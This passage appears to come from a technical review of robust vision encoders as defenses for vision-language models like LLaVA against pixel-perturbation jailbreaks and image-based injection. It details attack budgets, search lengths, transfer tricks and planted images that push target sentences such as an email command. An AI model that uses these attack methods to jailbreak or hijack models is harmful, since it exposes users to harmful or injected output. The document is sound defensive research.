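Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 around ΔCLIP with the usual recipe and called the result ΔLLaVA. For a second version, Δ²LLaVA, they also made the instruction-tuning stage adversarial. In this stage the VLM learns to answer questions about images, and the training now solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

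where θ stands for the weights in training, x for the image, δ for the perturbation, q for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the words of the correct answer. The attacker's step looks for the perturbation that makes the correct answer least likely, and the defender's step makes that answer more likely again. The search runs through the whole VLM, as a white-box attack on the finished system would.

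Wang and colleagues trained Δ²LLaVA⁴ against three PGD steps at 4/255 and Δ²LLaVA⁸ against five steps at 8/255. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the language model's weights. They also kept training the vision encoder, at one twentieth of the normal learning rate. Training Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

The table shows their results under attack, with CIDEr scores for COCO and percent accuracy for VQAv2.

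| Model | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 52.8 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 100.1 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 104.4 | 79.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 95.4 | 81.3 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning adds less, and its largest gain is on VQAv2 at the larger budget. FARE⁴ scores higher here than in Schlarmann and colleagues' test (52.8 against 40.9 on COCO at 4/255), which used a different random sample of images, but ΔLLaVA's lead is several times that difference.

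The second defense matters more when the attacker wants the model to output a specific sentence. Wang and colleagues tried to force each model to produce six target sentences, using ten images per sentence and 5,000 steps of APGD. At 4/255 the attack failed on every robust model. At 16/255, the budget Qi and colleagues used for their main jailbreak example, it succeeded in 65% of cases with FARE⁴ and 55% with ΔLLaVA, so the web-scale encoder alone helped little. The rate was 20% for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 3.3% (two of 60 cases) for Δ²LLaVA⁸. TeCoA⁴ also did fairly well at 27%, but its captions were the least accurate of any robust model's at 4/255. Wang and colleagues suspect that its answers tend to depend little on the image, which makes it hard to steer but not very useful.

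Regardless of how it was trained, ΔCLIP has a large advantage over FARE⁴ in model size and image resolution. It is a ViT-H/14, with about twice as many parameters as the ViT-L/14 behind FARE⁴, and it takes images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224. *Double Visual Defense* cannot show how much of the gain comes from these differences.

### Predicting which encoders will work in a VLM

Building a VLM around every candidate encoder would be slow, so Malik, Shamshad and colleagues looked for a quick test. Their candidates came from image classification. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarially training very large classifiers on DataComp-1B. Their largest model beat the previous record for ImageNet accuracy under ℓ∞ attack by 11.4 percentage points. AdvXL saves computation by starting with small images. One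 published schedule begins with billions of images at 84 pixels a side, followed by 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336.

AdvXL encoders learn to match images to the vectors of CLIP's text encoder and then go through adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. It was unclear whether they would still produce vectors that a language model could use after this last step. To find out, *Robust-LLaVA* looks for one matrix W that translates a robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's. Training adjusts W to make

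‖φ_c(x) − W · φ_r(x)‖²

as small as possible on average over ImageNet images, where φ_c is CLIP's image encoder and φ_r the robust one. Neither encoder changes. The translated vectors then go through CLIP's usual classification by comparison with text vectors, while an attacker perturbs the images with ten PGD steps at 1/255. LLaVA's projection layer also translates an encoder's vectors into another space. If a single matrix can translate them into CLIP's space without losing their robustness, the projection layer has a good chance of making them usable for Vicuna.

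The two AdvXL encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, kept between 40% and 85% accuracy across six datasets. Smaller classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% on all six. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) repeated the test with more encoders in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* and presented it as a way to predict which ones will transfer to a VLM.

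So far there is little evidence that the alignment test predicts how well an encoder will work in a VLM. Only three of the robust encoders with published test scores were built into one: the two AdvXL models and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The test ranked them correctly, but the ViT-B/16 is much smaller and was trained on far fewer images, so its weakness was easy to guess. ConvNeXt-L, a large classifier trained only on ImageNet, would have been more informative, but it was given the alignment test and left out of the VLM experiments.

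### A comparison at equal size

Malik and colleagues also compared encoders more fairly than earlier work had. The web-scale encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the AdvXL method applied to a ViT-L/14, the size of the original CLIP, without the final fine-tuning on ImageNet. They retrained FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ at 336 by 336 pixels, so the web-scale encoder has no advantage in size or resolution.

The table gives LLaVA's average scores at 8/255, twice the budget used to train FARE⁴. Captioning covers COCO and Flickr30k, and question answering covers VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz and OKVQA. The attack is the two-round version of APGD that Schlarmann and colleagues used.

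| Encoder in LLaVA | Data for adversarial training | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | ImageNet | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 32.9 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | web | 43.5 | 30.2 |

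AdvXLCLIP-L's captioning score is more than three times FARE⁴'s. AdvXLCLIP-L also beat FARE⁴ in OpenFlamingo, so the result does not depend on LLaVA's language model. AdPO, which had the best average of the plug-in methods at 4/255, scored close to FARE⁴ under this attack. In a separate jailbreak test, AdvXLCLIP-L also led to fewer toxic answers than FARE⁴.

A weaker attack makes the difference look much smaller. When the search used only one correct caption per image and a single round, FARE⁴ scored 39.0 and AdvXLCLIP-L 64.1. The ratio between the scores falls from 3.2 to 1.6, mainly because the weaker attack greatly inflates FARE⁴'s score.

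Malik and colleagues' table does not show whether FARE⁴ scored low because it had to stay close to CLIP, as they claim, or because it was trained on a small dataset. The encoders that did well did not have to stay close to CLIP, but they had also trained on vastly more images. Removing the requirement is not enough by itself, since ViT-B/16 also lacked it and did worse than FARE⁴. An encoder trained on web-scale data to stay close to CLIP would help distinguish the two explanations, but the table does not include one.

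It is also uncertain how much the language model's adaptation contributes. Malik and colleagues say they built all these VLMs with standard LLaVA training, which would mean they trained LLaVA around FARE⁴ too, but elsewhere they call FARE⁴ a plug-and-play baseline. If they did train LLaVA around it, adaptation alone cannot close the gap.

Their other main conclusion is that scale alone is not enough and the encoder must train on images and text together. But the only encoder trained without text is again ViT-B/16, which is small in every respect. A proper test would need a large encoder trained adversarially on billions of images without captions. The table does suggest that the final fine-tuning on ImageNet does harm, since AdvXLCLIP-L beats AdvXL-G despite being less than a third of its size. The relative difference is largest on TextVQA, where the questions are about text in the image.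 AdvXLCLIP-L scores 16.4% on it under attack, and AdvXL-G scores 9.4%.

### Adversarial tuning fails on an ordinary encoder

Adversarial instruction tuning helps a VLM with a robust encoder, but it failed in two attempts with the original CLIP. When Malik and colleagues tried it with CLIP frozen, using three PGD steps at 4/255, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question answering fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the two-round attack at 8/255, both scores were close to zero, as they had been without the adversarial tuning. Making the first training stage adversarial as well raised clean captioning only to 60.8 and did not make the model robust. Wang and colleagues had tried the same thing a year earlier and reported a "completely crashed model".

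Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to the fragility of CLIP's vectors. A perturbation of 4/255 can change these vectors so much that they contain little information about the image. The language model then has to learn the right answers from unreliable input, and it can reduce its loss mainly by relying less on the image. That would explain why it also describes clean images badly.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same tuning raised captioning under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question answering from 25.9% to 30.2%. The captioning gain is small enough to be chance with 500 images per dataset. The question-answering gain is more convincing because scores rose on all four datasets, and Wang and colleagues also found larger gains in question answering than in captioning. At 8/255, moving from ΔLLaVA to Δ²LLaVA⁸ added 11.3 points on VQAv2, compared with 4.9 on COCO and 0.4 on Flickr30k, which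 are captioning datasets.

The two groups disagree on whether the encoder should keep learning at this stage. When Malik and colleagues kept training it, the captioning score under attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1, lower than the score without any adversarial tuning. Wang and colleagues updated ΔCLIP and still improved their results, possibly because of the low learning rate. They published no version with a frozen encoder, so freezing might have worked better for them too.

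### Adding a second encoder

Some developers give a VLM two vision encoders so that it captures more detail. Pairing a robust encoder for protection with the original CLIP for clean accuracy might therefore be another shortcut. *Robust-LLaVA* tests this by connecting AdvXL-G and a second encoder to the same language model, each through its own projection layer. The COCO scores below come from a single-round APGD attack at 4/255.

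| Second encoder | Second encoder alone | Both encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| AdvXL-H | 93.8 | 94.4 |

AdvXL-G alone scores 93.2 under attack. Adding CLIP raises the clean score from 110.4 to 125.9, about the level of CLIP alone, but removes nearly all the robustness. Each pair of encoders does only slightly better under attack than the less robust encoder in it does alone.

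The language model probably learns to depend on CLIP's vectors because they are more informative for clean images. An attacker would then need to corrupt only those vectors. Adversarial instruction tuning might teach the language model to depend more on the robust encoder, but these experiments did not include it. For now, a developer who adds an ordinary encoder to a robust VLM should expect to lose most of the protection.

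### Encoders in newer VLMs

All of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, and Wang and colleagues list the restriction to CLIP-based models as a limitation of their work. Research on plug-in replacements still focused on CLIP-based models in July 2026, when Wang and colleagues published DAFT, although they expect their method to work with other encoders.

Many newer VLMs use SigLIP, an encoder that Google trained on image-text pairs with a loss that scores each pairing separately. None of the robust encoders described so far is a version of SigLIP, and no robust version seems to have been published. Malik and colleagues use SigLIP only to help generate attacks on other models. In principle the methods should carry over, because an attacker's step can raise SigLIP's loss just as it can raise CLIP's, and FARE needs only a frozen copy of the encoder it protects.

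SigLIP 2 holds up better than CLIP when images vary in natural ways, according to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026). Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders often did worse than ordinary CLIP in the same tests. Natural variation is a different problem from a worst-case search over pixels, so SigLIP 2's results are not evidence that it would withstand a pixel-perturbation jailbreak.

When a developer trains a VLM's encoder together with its language model, the encoder drifts away from any public version, so a ready-made robust CLIP would no longer fit. Someone with access to the drifted encoder's weights could fine-tune a robust copy with FARE's loss, but for a closed model only the developer has that access.

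Other VLMs pass image patches almost directly to the language model, so they have no separate vision encoder to replace with a robust one. Their developers could still train the whole model adversarially. Adversarial tuning at the end of training did not repair ordinary CLIP's fragile visual features, which suggests that developers would have to start early, while the model is still learning to process images.

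## How much robust encoders cut pixel-perturbation jailbreaks

A VLM that captions attacked photographs well may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Schlarmann, Hossain and Malik, each with colleagues, tested robust encoders in LLaVA against pixel-perturbation jailbreaks, and their results range from nearly full protection to none. Only Schlarmann's group reported how often the model gives harmful answers without an attack, and the other results are hard to interpret without that baseline.

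### Forty harmful prompts

Schlarmann and colleagues used the attack of Qi and colleagues, which optimises an image to make 66 hateful sentences more probable. They ran the attack separately for each encoder, so each system faced an image made specifically for it. Each system then received 40 harmful prompts, also from Qi and colleagues: 11 requests for attacks on people's identity, 13 for disinformation, 13 for help with crime, and three prompts concerning threats to humanity. In describing the test, Schlarmann and colleagues do not say who or what judged the answers. Qi and colleagues judged answers by reading them.

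The table shows how many of the 40 prompts got a harmful answer. The figure in brackets is the increase over the same system with a clean image.

| Encoder | Clean image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 (+12) | 28 (+16) | 36 (+24) |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 (0) | 14 (0) | 23 (+9) |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 (+2) | 16 (+3) | 23 (+10) |

If S(ε) is the number of harmful answers at budget ε, the attack's own contribution is

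S(ε) − S(0)

At 16/255, the attack adds 24 − 12 = 12 harmful answers with CLIP and 15 − 13 = 2 with FARE⁴, a reduction of 83%. Comparing only the attacked counts, 24 and 15, gives a reduction of just 38%, because LLaVA with FARE⁴ gives about as many harmful answers when the image is clean. At 64/255, 16 times the budget used to train FARE⁴, the attack adds 24 harmful answers with CLIP and 10 with FARE⁴, a reduction of 58%.

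FARE⁴ removes much of the harmful compliance that the perturbation adds, but the model still complies with some harmful requests when the image is clean. This is expected, because FARE⁴ replaces only the vision encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. It therefore doesn't help against a user who attaches an ordinary photo and types a harmful request. On the disinformation prompts, LLaVA with FARE⁴ gives eight harmful answers out of 13 even with a clean image.

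The 66 sentences the attack optimises for are all abusive, and it has the most effect on prompts about identity. At 16/255, harmful answers to these prompts rise from four to ten out of 11 with CLIP and stay at three with FARE⁴. At 64/255 they rise to nine with FARE⁴, which accounts for six of the ten harmful answers the attack adds across all prompts. On crime prompts, the attack at 64/255 raises the count from one to nine out of 13 with CLIP, but only from one to two with FARE⁴. A large perturbation may still push the model with FARE⁴ towards the abuse the attacker optimised for, with less spillover into other kinds of harm, but this reading is tentative because the counts are very small.

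With only forty prompts, chance could also shift the totals considerably. With a clean image, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful answers is 18% to 45% with CLIP and 20% to 48% with FARE⁴. At 16/255 the intervals are 45% to 74% and 24% to 53%, and at 64/255 they are 77% to 96% and 42% to 71%. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for the number of harmful answers that the attack adds.

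| Budget | Added with CLIP | Added with FARE⁴ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12 (4 to 20) | 2 (−6 to 10) | 10 (−2 to 22) |
| 32/255 | 16 (8 to 24) | 3 (−5 to 11) | 13 (1 to 25) |
| 64/255 | 24 (17 to 31) | 10 (2 to 18) | 14 (3 to 25) |

These intervals treat each count as a separate random sample, but all the counts come from the same 40 prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably narrow them. At 16/255 the interval for the difference just includes zero, so this budget alone does not establish that FARE⁴ reduces the attack's effect. The results at the larger budgets do establish this, and TeCoA⁴ shows the same pattern. FARE⁴ does not stop the attack completely, since at 64/255 the interval for the number of answers the attack adds with FARE⁴ lies above zero.

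Schlarmann and colleagues themselves call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

### Comparison with JailGuard and DiffPure

Hossain and Imteaj compared Sim-CLIP+⁴ and FARE⁴ with two defenses that keep the original encoder. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input and checks how much the model's answers vary between them, because an attack that depends on exact pixel values may fail on some copies. DiffPure adds noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then reconstructs a clean picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

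They tested these defenses in two versions of LLaVA. One uses the language model Vicuna-7B, and the other uses Llama-2-13B, which had more thorough training to refuse harmful requests.

The first attack, ImgJP (Image Jailbreaking Prompt), optimises an image so that the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Hossain and Imteaj set the budget to 16/255 and used 25 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They optimised the image on another VLM, MiniGPT-4, which also judged the answers.

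The second attack comes from Qi and colleagues. Hossain and Imteaj used LLaVA with Llama-2 to make one image at 16/255 and one at 128/255, then used the same two images against every defense. They took 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts that tend to draw toxic output from language models. Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, rated the answers on six attributes, including profanity and threats.

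Both are transfer attacks against the robust encoders, because nobody optimised the images through those encoders. The table gives attack success rates for ImgJP and average toxicity for the other attack, all in percent. DiffPure appears twice, with low and high added noise, and was not tested against ImgJP.

| Defense | ImgJP, Vicuna | ImgJP, Llama-2 | Toxicity, Vicuna, 16/255 | Toxicity, Vicuna, 128/255 | Toxicity, Llama-2, 16/255 | Toxicity, Llama-2, 128/255 |
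|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 34.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| JailGuard | 26.0 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 15.0 | 16.4 |
| DiffPure, low noise | – | – | 24.4 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 15.5 |
| DiffPure, high noise | – | – | 21.3 | 23.6 | 17.4 | 15.2 |
| FARE⁴ | 24.0 | 18.3 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 21.0 | 15.2 |
| Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 19.3 | 15.0 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 |

Both robust encoders defend against ImgJP better than JailGuard does. Sim-CLIP+⁴ cuts the success rate on the Vicuna model from 34.0% to 19.3%, and FARE⁴ cuts it to 24.0%. But with 25 prompts, each answer changes the rate by four percentage points, so Sim-CLIP+⁴'s improvement amounts to fewer than four prompts and could easily be due to chance.

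The toxicity results for FARE⁴ are mixed. At 16/255 it does no better than plain CLIP on the Llama-2 model, scoring 21.0 against CLIP's 20.8. Hossain and Imteaj describe this as worse than having no defense, but the 20.8 seems to be a mistake. It should be the average of seven percentages, one for each toxic attribute and one for answers with at least one of them, but those seven average 21.4. The same row also lists 43% of answers as having at least one toxic attribute and 48% as having the attribute "toxicity", which is impossible. Given these errors, differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

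Sim-CLIP+⁴ has the best score in five of the six columns. DiffPure with high noise trails it by at most one point in two of the four toxicity columns and beats it in a third. On these numbers, a robust encoder is about as effective as purifying the image. But a robust encoder takes no longer to run than the one it replaces, whereas JailGuard has to query the VLM several times for each input and DiffPure has to run a diffusion model on each image. According to Hossain and Imteaj, JailGuard also depends on the language model's safety training.

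There is no clean-image rate to subtract for either attack. On the Llama-2 model at 128/255, all five defended systems score between 14.2 and 16.4, although they work in different ways, and Sim-CLIP+⁴ scores almost the same at both budgets. This is what we would expect if the defenses removed nearly all of the attack's effect and the remaining 14 to 16 points were the model's usual response to provocative prompts. If so, none of these defenses could lower the score much further. Running the same 100 prompts with an unaltered image would have tested this.

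### Twelve hundred toxic prompts

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test. They also used Qi and colleagues' attack, but optimised the images on each defended system. They paired the images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers above 0.5 counted as toxic.

The table gives the number of toxic answers. The AdvXL-G row comes from *Robust-LLaVA*, an earlier paper in which Malik and colleagues ran the same test. The teams overlap and the results for CLIP, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ are identical in both papers, so the two papers count as one test.

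| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |
| AdvXL-G | 139 | 137 | 231 |

At 16/255, FARE⁴ cuts toxic answers by about half, from 573 to 274. With this many prompts, the margin of error for a single count is about 30 answers, so the reduction is much larger than chance would explain. The web-scale encoders do better, with 196 toxic answers for the best system in the 2026 paper and 139 for AdvXL-G.

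At 128/255, LLaVA gives more toxic answers with FARE⁴ than with the original CLIP, 626 against 541. This budget is 32 times the one used to train FARE⁴ and lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to half its range. The web-scale encoders still protect LLaVA substantially at this budget, with 231 to 271 toxic answers. The main text of *Robust-LLaVA* presents the counts for 64/255 as results for 128/255, which obscures how badly FARE⁴ does here. The correct figures are in its appendix.

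Neither paper gives a clean-image rate. How much of the attack's effect FARE⁴ removes at 16/255 therefore depends on an unknown number b, the toxic answers that LLaVA would give to the same prompts with an ordinary picture. If b is the same for both encoders, as it nearly was in Schlarmann and colleagues' test, the share removed is

1 − (274 − b) / (573 − b)

This equals 52% if b is 0, 63% if b is 100 and 80% if b is 200. The low count for AdvXL-G suggests that b may be below 140, but that is uncertain because AdvXL-G is part of a separately trained VLM that may be less prone to toxic language in general.

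The results for individual attributes also help separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary behaviour. The attack optimises for abuse of particular groups, and at 16/255 FARE⁴ cuts the number of answers that attack someone's identity by 91%, from 131 with CLIP to 12. Obscene answers fall only from 443 to 226, but many of them may be the model's normal response to obscene prompts, which no encoder can be expected to remove. At 64/255, FARE⁴ reduces identity attacks only from 72 to 59. Schlarmann and colleagues also found that answers about identity returned at this budget, so FARE⁴ starts to fail against this attack at the same budget in both tests.

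The ranking of the robust encoders is less clear. Sim-CLIP⁴ beats FARE⁴ at 16/255 and 128/255 but does clearly worse at 64/255. Adversarial instruction tuning lowers the count at all three budgets, by 21, 20 and 10 answers, but each difference is small enough to be chance. All 21 figures in the AdvXLCLIP-L row, counting the individual attributes, are identical to those *Robust-LLaVA* gives for AdvXL-H, a different encoder, so one of the two labels is presumably wrong.

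If the labels in the table are right, an encoder's performance on captions does not predict its performance on jailbreaks. LLaVA captioned attacked images better with AdvXLCLIP-L than with AdvXL-G, but it also gave more toxic answers with AdvXLCLIP-L at every perturbation budget. A developer who wants protection against jailbreaks would have to test for it directly.

Toxic language is an imperfect measure of jailbreaking. A model can politely explain how to commit a crime, and Detoxify would probably not flag the answer. It can also produce insults without helping anyone do harm. Schlarmann and colleagues' 40 prompts come closer to measuring compliance with harmful requests, but a test that combined their kind of prompts with Malik and colleagues' sample size would be more useful than either existing test.

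### Where the tests conflict

The two toxicity tests give conflicting results for FARE⁴ at both perturbation budgets they share. At 16/255, Malik and colleagues find that it halves the number of toxic answers, while Hossain and Imteaj find a small benefit on one language model and none on the other. At 128/255, FARE⁴ halves average toxicity on Hossain and Imteaj's Llama-2 model, from 30.4 to 15.2, but makes toxicity worse in Malik and colleagues' test.

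The results at 128/255 probably differ because Hossain and Imteaj reused images made on another system, while Malik and colleagues optimised the image through FARE⁴ itself. FARE⁴ resists reused images well, but this budget was large enough for the direct optimisation to succeed. Malik and colleagues' result is the better guide to how well FARE⁴ resists an attacker who has its weights.

Transfer cannot explain the difference at 16/255, because a reused image should be easier to resist than one made for FARE⁴. Chance probably explains some of the difference, since Hossain and Imteaj used only 100 prompts, but it may not explain all of it. On their Vicuna model, the share of answers with any toxic attribute fell from 52% to 48%. Malik and colleagues, who also used Vicuna, found a drop of about 25 percentage points, which is outside the smaller test's margin of error.

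The choice of prompts could account for the rest. Hossain and Imteaj selected theirs for violence, toxicity and profanity. If the model answers nearly half of these offensively even when the image is harmless, the attack adds little and no encoder can reduce the share of offensive answers much. Sim-CLIP+⁴ and high-noise DiffPure both leave that share at 40%, which fits this explanation. Malik and colleagues' prompts seem to provoke the model less, since the share falls to about 12% with AdvXL-G. The two groups also used different judges, which adds to the uncertainty. Each group's rate of offensive answers on clean images would probably settle the question.

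The three tests disagree about FARE⁴, but in each of them at least one robust encoder gives clearly fewer harmful or toxic answers than CLIP at 16/255, and no encoder brings them close to zero. Schlarmann and colleagues' subtraction is the best available explanation for the harmful answers that remain, though it rests on 40 prompts and one fairly permissive VLM. On a model that refuses almost everything when the image is clean, an encoder that cancelled the attack would leave few harmful answers.

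### Smaller budgets and a different kind of model

All of these jailbreak tests use budgets of at least 16/255, whereas FARE⁴, TeCoA⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ were trained for 4/255. The closest evidence for smaller budgets comes from attacks that force the model to output a fixed sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 attempts at 4/255 against LLaVA with each of FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴, and none succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases with FARE² and 3.3% with TeCoA², the versions trained at 2/255. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and succeeded in 12% of cases with FARE⁴, 2.7% with Sim-CLIP⁴ and none with AdvXL-G.

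Wang and colleagues' 65% success rate against FARE⁴ at 16/255 shows how quickly this protection fades. It is also at odds with Schlarmann and colleagues' finding of only two extra harmful answers at the same budget. Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues tried to produce one exact sentence for one image and prompt, while Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the model comply with 40 unrelated requests. Still, an attacker who can make the model produce an exact sentence could probably get more than two extra harmful answers.

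Outside VLMs, *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) tests FARE in image generators that accept a picture as part of the prompt. These generators also encode the picture with CLIP, and an attacker can perturb the picture to make them produce nudity. FARE protected both generators that use CLIP's summary of the whole image and those that use the separate patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, although in the latter, generated faces resembled the original person less. LLaVA takes its input from the same layer, so the result supports the view that FARE makes the whole encoder more robust, not only the single vector it was trained on.

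## What a stronger or better-informed attacker can still do

A robust encoder limits the effect of small pixel changes, but some attackers can make large ones. A third party who plants an image for someone else to open has to keep the perturbation faint enough to escape notice, and FARE⁴'s training budget of 4/255 roughly covers perturbations of that size. A user who wants to jailbreak the model supplies the image and can alter it far beyond that budget. Even at small budgets, the measured protection depends on how hard the testers searched for successful attacks.

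### Planted images and the user's own images

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE mainly to defend against a third-party attacker. In their scenario, someone posts a doctored photograph on the web, and an honest user who asks a VLM about it gets an answer containing a phishing link or a false claim about vaccines. One of their six target sentences is a command to an email program, which a VLM that can send email might carry out. At 4/255 a careful viewer may already notice the perturbation, so this attacker cannot make it much larger.

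A robust encoder also makes planted images easier to spot. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on robust models left more visible artifacts than attacks on the original CLIP.

A user who attacks the model doesn't need to hide the changes to the image from anyone, so jailbreak tests can use perturbation budgets far above 4/255. Both optimisation attacks that Hossain and Imteaj used can even start from random noise instead of a photograph.

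A third-party attacker can also distort the image visibly when no person looks at it. An assistant that opens attachments or web pages automatically would process such an image like any other, so its developer should not count on the attacker limiting the perturbation to 4/255.

### Forcing an exact sentence

Protection fades as the attacker's budget grows. This is clearest with attacks that force the model to produce an exact sentence, because their success is easy to judge. The table gives the success rate at three budgets in Wang and colleagues' test, with the CIDEr score of the model's answers under attack in brackets.

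| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 100% (0.7) | 100% (0.7) | 100% (0.7) |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 0% (65.2) | 0% (54.5) | 26.7% (21.9) |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 0% (80.4) | 1.7% (57.9) | 65.0% (8.0) |
| ΔLLaVA | 0% (121.1) | 1.7% (103.5) | 55.0% (18.3) |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 0% (113.3) | 0% (91.3) | 20.0% (41.2) |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 0% (107.8) | 0% (94.5) | 3.3% (37.0) |

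FARE⁴ still resists attacks with twice the perturbation budget used in its training, but mostly fails at four times that budget. Δ²LLaVA⁸, which had adversarial training at both stages, almost never outputs the attacker's target sentence at 16/255, but the attack still makes its descriptions of the image much worse.

Some attacks that count as failures nearly succeed. When the target output was an instruction to readers to sell their stocks, LLaVA with FARE⁴ answered "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road" under a perturbation of 8/255. The perturbation had evidently put part of the target into the answer.

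The averages also depend on the choice of sentences. At 16/255, the attack on ΔLLaVA succeeded on all ten images with the stock-market sentence and on none with the email command. For FARE⁴, the rates were 90% and 20%. An attacker who needs only one short false statement therefore has better odds than the average success rate.

All 150 attempts that Schlarmann and colleagues made on FARE⁴ at 4/255 failed, but this result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. That could be enough for a third party, who can try many photographs in private and publish only one that works. At a true rate of 1%, the third party would need about 100 photographs on average to get one success.

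### Longer and better searches

An attack with too few steps can make a model look safer than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder at 2/255 and succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all of them with 10,000. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for a 100% success rate.

Attacks on robust encoders need even longer searches. The supplement to *SLADE*, a paper on another fine-tuned CLIP encoder, reports an attack success rate against TeCoA⁴ of 0% after 1,000 steps and 15% after 20,000.

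A stronger attack can also run faster. On OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴, an earlier attack reduced the COCO captioning score to 55.6 at 4/255. The two-round attack that Schlarmann and colleagues used instead reduced it to 21.7 with the same encoder, and cut the average running time from about five hours to 40 minutes.

Such differences may explain why results for FARE⁴ at 8/255 disagree so much. The success rate is 1.7% in Wang and colleagues' table and 12% in *Robust-LLaVA*. Malik and colleagues reported in 2026 that exact-sentence attacks at this budget largely succeed. They used 10,000 steps, twice as many as Wang's group, and three target sentences instead of six. Their retrained FARE⁴ also takes images with 2.25 times as many pixel values, which gives the attacker more values to change at the same budget. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, but FARE⁴ is probably not safe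 against attacks at 8/255.

### Attackers who lack the weights

Malik and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between encoders in LLaVA, using COCO captioning and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each row of the table corresponds to the encoder used to make the adversarial images, and each column to the encoder that received them.

| Images made on | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
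| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE⁴ | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |

As in Schlarmann and colleagues' test, adversarial images made on CLIP barely affect the robust encoders, but those made on FARE⁴ cut CLIP's score from about 126 on clean photographs to 44.9. FARE⁴ stays close to the original CLIP, so the two probably still share weaknesses. An attacker who does not know whether a developer has replaced CLIP with FARE⁴ could therefore harm both versions with one image made on FARE⁴. The web-scale AdvXL encoders largely avoid this problem.

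Attackers can also optimise an image on several models at once so that it transfers better to others. Malik and colleagues did this at 16/255 with five vision models, including SigLIP and two sizes of ordinary CLIP besides the one in LLaVA. They asked LLaVA to describe 100 attacked photographs and had GPT-4 check whether it named the main object. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders scored 10 to 12% higher than the closest robust baseline.

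### Whether the jailbreak tests searched hard enough

A poor search for damaging images makes a defense look better than it is, and some defenses weaken the search themselves through gradient masking. The damaging images still exist, but the model's output is so flat or so irregular near the clean image that the gradient no longer leads to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) broke several published defenses that worked this way. Since then, researchers have treated masked gradients as a warning sign and expected defenders to test their own systems with attacks adapted to the defense.

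Hossain and Imteaj say Sim-CLIP+ makes attacks harder by "effectively obfuscating gradients", which they present as a strength. If this were literally true, it would be a reason to distrust the results for Sim-CLIP+. The wording is probably loose, since Sim-CLIP+ uses ordinary adversarial training and attackers still seem able to use its gradients to find damaging images. When Malik and colleagues attacked Sim-CLIP⁴ directly at 8/255, its COCO score fell from 106.8 to 15.0.

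The larger problem with Hossain and Imteaj's evaluation is that it uses only transfer attacks. These get around masked gradients because the adversarial images are made without using the defended encoder, but images made for an ordinary encoder barely affect a robust one.

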